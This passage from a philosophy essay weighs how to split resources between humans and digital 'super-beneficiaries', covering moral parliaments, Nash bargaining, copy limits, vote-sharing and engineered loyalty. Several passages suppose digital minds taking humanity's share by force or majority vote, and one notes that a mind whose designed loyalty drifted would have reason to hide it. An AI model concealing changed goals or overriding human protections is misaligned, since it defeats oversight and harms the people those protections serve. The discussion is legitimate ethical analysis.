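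Using expected moral value to choose between theories can also count against totalism. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, imagine a theory on which killing any insect, even by accident, is as bad as killing a person. Hardly anyone believes this, but so many insects die that the theory could dominate our decisions. A totalist who uses expected moral value to win the argument about humans may then have to put saving insects ahead of what totalism recommends.

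### Giving each theory a say

Ann's calculation assumed that a unit of welfare for a living person matters equally on both theories. She could instead rescale the theories so that the difference between the best and worst policies is the same on each. She could then compare the policies using the scores in the first table. If C scores 90 per cent by human standards, it has the highest expected score whenever her credence in totalism is between about 9 and 99.99 per cent.

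This rescaling gives each theory equal influence, but it makes Ann's best choice depend on which options are available. Suppose A is no longer available. C is then the worst option for a totalist, so it gets the lowest possible score, even though it provides 99.99 per cent of the welfare. Ann should then choose B if she thinks totalism is even slightly more likely than not.

Newberry and Ord propose an imaginary parliament instead. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to Ann's credence in it. The delegates negotiate and then vote, believing that a lottery will pick the winner and that each option's chance will equal its share of the votes. Suppose 99 delegates are totalists and one defends humanity. Without a deal, B has a 99 per cent chance and A has a 1 per cent chance. The totalists prefer C because it guarantees them 99.99 per cent of the welfare, and the other delegate much prefers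 C to a 1 per cent chance of A, so all hundred vote for C.

In fact there is no lottery, and the option with the most votes wins. Newberry and Ord have the delegates deceived so that an option with hardly any support can't win by luck. If the delegates knew the truth, the 99 totalists could vote for B. We can stipulate that imaginary delegates never find out, but Newberry and Ord acknowledge that real ones would.

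The parliament also has to decide everything at once. If it first excludes A and meets again to choose between B and C, the totalists have nothing to fear from the lottery, because they get 99.99 per cent even if they lose. Newberry and Ord accept that deciding separately can lead to a series of choices that every delegate considers worse than another available series. But a single decision about everything that will ever happen would be impossibly complicated.

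### How bargaining power changes the shares

*A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) treats moral theories as parties to a negotiation. It uses the Nash bargaining solution, the agreement that maximises the product of the parties' gains over what each would get without an agreement.

We can apply this to the three policies. Let *h* be humanity's share of the resources, and let human welfare be *h*/(*h* + *s*). If *s* is 1/90,000, a share of 0.01 per cent gives people 90 per cent of the highest possible welfare. Suppose that without an agreement humans get nothing, while super-beneficiaries get a share *d* and the rest is lost in the fighting. If both sides have equal weight, we maximise

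(1 − *h* − *d*) × *h*/(*h* + *s*),

which gives *h* = √(*s*² + *s*(1 − *d*)) − *s*.

| What super-beneficiaries get without a deal (*d*) | Humanity's share with a deal | Human welfare, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.33% | 99.7% |
| 99.9% | 0.0095% | 89.5% |
| 99.999% | 0.0004% | 27% |

Humanity gets 33 times as much as under C if both sides would lose everything without a deal. Shulman and Bostrom's figure is about right if super-beneficiaries could take 99.9 per cent of resources by force. If they could take almost everything, people get too little to live well by this measure.

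When the parties are theories in Ann's mind, none can take anything by force, and she can weight them by her credences. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find that bargaining seems less likely than the expected-value method to let a very improbable theory dominate, but they tentatively prefer at least one version of that method. In *Wheeling and dealing*, Plant (2022) considers giving each theory a share of a person's resources to bargain with, in proportion to the person's credence in it. A totalist with 10 per cent credence in a human-centred view would then set aside 10 per cent of their resources for that view, a thousand times humanity's share under C.

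A bargain between real parties depends on how much power each has. Shulman and Bostrom worry that basing moral claims on bargaining comes "perilously close to 'might makes right'", and that it gives no guidance to people who want to help those with nothing to bargain with. Forethought's essay also warns that the result can depend on when the parties negotiate. People might accept a modest share while they are poor by future standards, then want whole galaxies once they are rich. Digital minds have no bargaining power before they exist, but may have nearly all of it soon afterwards.

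### After the new minds exist

Suppose people adopt C, and a century later super-beneficiaries run the world. Totalists never thought C was the best split. They agreed to it because they might otherwise have ended up with A. Now that this danger has passed, they would want to take back the share they conceded to humans. Someone who accepts Hong's group prioritarianism, which also gives humans about 0.01 per cent when k is 10,000, would still think the split was best.

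The last 0.01 per cent is small compared with the rest but large in absolute terms. If a digital mind needs 1/120 of the energy that a human body does, 0.01 per cent of the Sun's output could support about 46 billion trillion digital minds. Total utilitarians would therefore take it if they could do so without a fight.

A selfish majority might be safer for humans. If wealthy digital minds divided humanity's share among themselves, each would be only 0.01 per cent richer, and few would start a war for that. They might even be generous and leave humans a larger share. Forethought's essay estimates that billionaires give away about 6 per cent of what their wealth could earn, which is a modest proportion but 600 times humanity's share under C.

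However, this safety depends on the digital minds staying wealthy. If a billion of them doubled in number every month and could build hardware fast enough, they would need the Sun's entire output in less than five years. Each would then have barely enough to survive and would be tempted to take humanity's share. Human population growth matters too. If it were 1 per cent a year, then even with 0.01 per cent of the Sun's output, people would have only as much energy each as they do today after a little over 2,000 years.

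Digital minds may have a selfish reason to keep the agreement, since newer models could displace them too. If they took the humans' share because they were stronger, they could set a precedent for later models to take theirs. They might prefer a rule that protects whoever was there first. This reason is weaker if they can upgrade themselves, or if newer minds are already strong enough to ignore them.

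The institutions that protect humans would also have to last a very long time from the digital minds' point of view. A mind that runs 1,000 times as fast as ours would experience a century as 100,000 years. No human constitution has come close to lasting that long, and these minds would have all that time to look for loopholes.

The Forethought essay suggests that superintelligent systems could make contracts that nobody can break. If so, people could make C binding before creating the super-beneficiaries, and totalists couldn't back out if they later regretted it. But the digital minds would be bound by a contract they never signed, and nobody could correct it if the shares turned out to be unfair. Unbreakable promises would also make threats more credible. Someone who didn't care about suffering could promise to create a billion minds in agony unless totalists handed over their galaxies.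 Carrying out even a few such threats could do more harm than the settlement did good.

### Limits on copying and voting

Shulman and Bostrom suggest two ways to enforce a limit on how quickly digital minds reproduce. One is to require anyone who wants to create a mind to post a bond large enough to meet its needs. The other is to issue a fixed number of permits.

A bond ensures that new minds don't arrive destitute, but it doesn't limit how many there are. The rich could still make as many copies as they could afford, and those copies might vote to take humanity's share. Permits limit numbers only if almost nobody evades them. Suppose one mind in a million makes illegal copies, and these copies do the same, so that their number doubles every month. After 20 months there would be as many of them as law-abiding minds.

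Shulman and Bostrom propose that creators share their vote with their copies, so a mind and its 999 copies would have one vote between them. This works well at first, when all 1,000 agree about nearly everything. A hundred years later they may have different friends, jobs and politics, but each will still have only a thousandth of a vote. We would think it very unfair to give a person less of a vote because they had many siblings.

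Sharing votes doesn't protect humans from a majority of digital minds who each start with a vote of their own. Humans would need rights that an ordinary majority can't remove, and those rights would last only as long as most digital minds, or whoever controlled the police and the army, respected them.

### Minds designed to agree

Shulman and Bostrom consider giving digital minds a desire to uphold a compromise over resources. If a large majority of them lived very well, supported humanity's rights and designed their successors to do the same, nobody would have to restrain them by force.

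Small errors in copying this desire could add up. Suppose each new generation has a 99.9 per cent chance of inheriting it. If nobody corrects the failures, only about 37 per cent of lineages will still have the desire after a thousand generations. At one generation a month, that would take about 83 years. A loyal majority could look for failures and repair them, so the desire might last much longer. But the majority would have to keep checking forever, and a mind that had lost the desire would have reason to hide it.

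Many people will also find the plan morally disturbing. If parents altered an embryo's genes to make their daughter want to give them part of her income, we would probably think they had wronged her, even if she paid gladly. Shulman and Bostrom mention the concern that such control bypasses the child's own mind and will because it happens before she is born. Their non-discrimination principles require us to ask whether the same objection applies to digital minds.

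They see two differences between engineering a child and designing a digital mind. A child will have some character even if her parents don't choose it, but programmers may have no default to fall back on. They have to train a mind on some objective, so they might as well choose one with good results. An engineered child might also have deeper desires that conflict with the one her parents gave her, and might feel guilty or frustrated all her life, whereas designers could perhaps give a digital mind a mild concern for humans that fits comfortably with its other desires.

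The second reply is the stronger of the two, because having to make a choice doesn't justify making it for our own benefit. Parents have to send their daughter to some school, but they shouldn't pick one that trains her to hand over her wages to them. However, if the desire causes no inner conflict and the mind gives up only 0.01 per cent of what it could have had, it is hard to say how we have harmed it. We also teach children to respect their elders and obey the law, partly for our own benefit.

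Shulman and Bostrom compare humanity to minorities that most people think it is acceptable to support at considerable expense, such as the elderly, disabled people, white rhinos and the British royal family. The comparison with the elderly is weaker because most of us expect to be old one day, whereas digital minds will never be human. The rhinos are a closer match because we protect them although they can do nothing for us in return, and we don't consider this theft from everyone who could have used their land.

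Shulman and Bostrom think the case for protecting humans is even stronger if the digital minds support the arrangement. But programmers who can design a mind to be content with 99.99 per cent of the resources can probably design one to be content with 1 per cent, or with nothing but work. All of these minds would agree to their share, so we can't use their agreement to judge which division is fair. Anyone who wants to design minds that accept C has to show that C is fair to those minds without relying on their consent.
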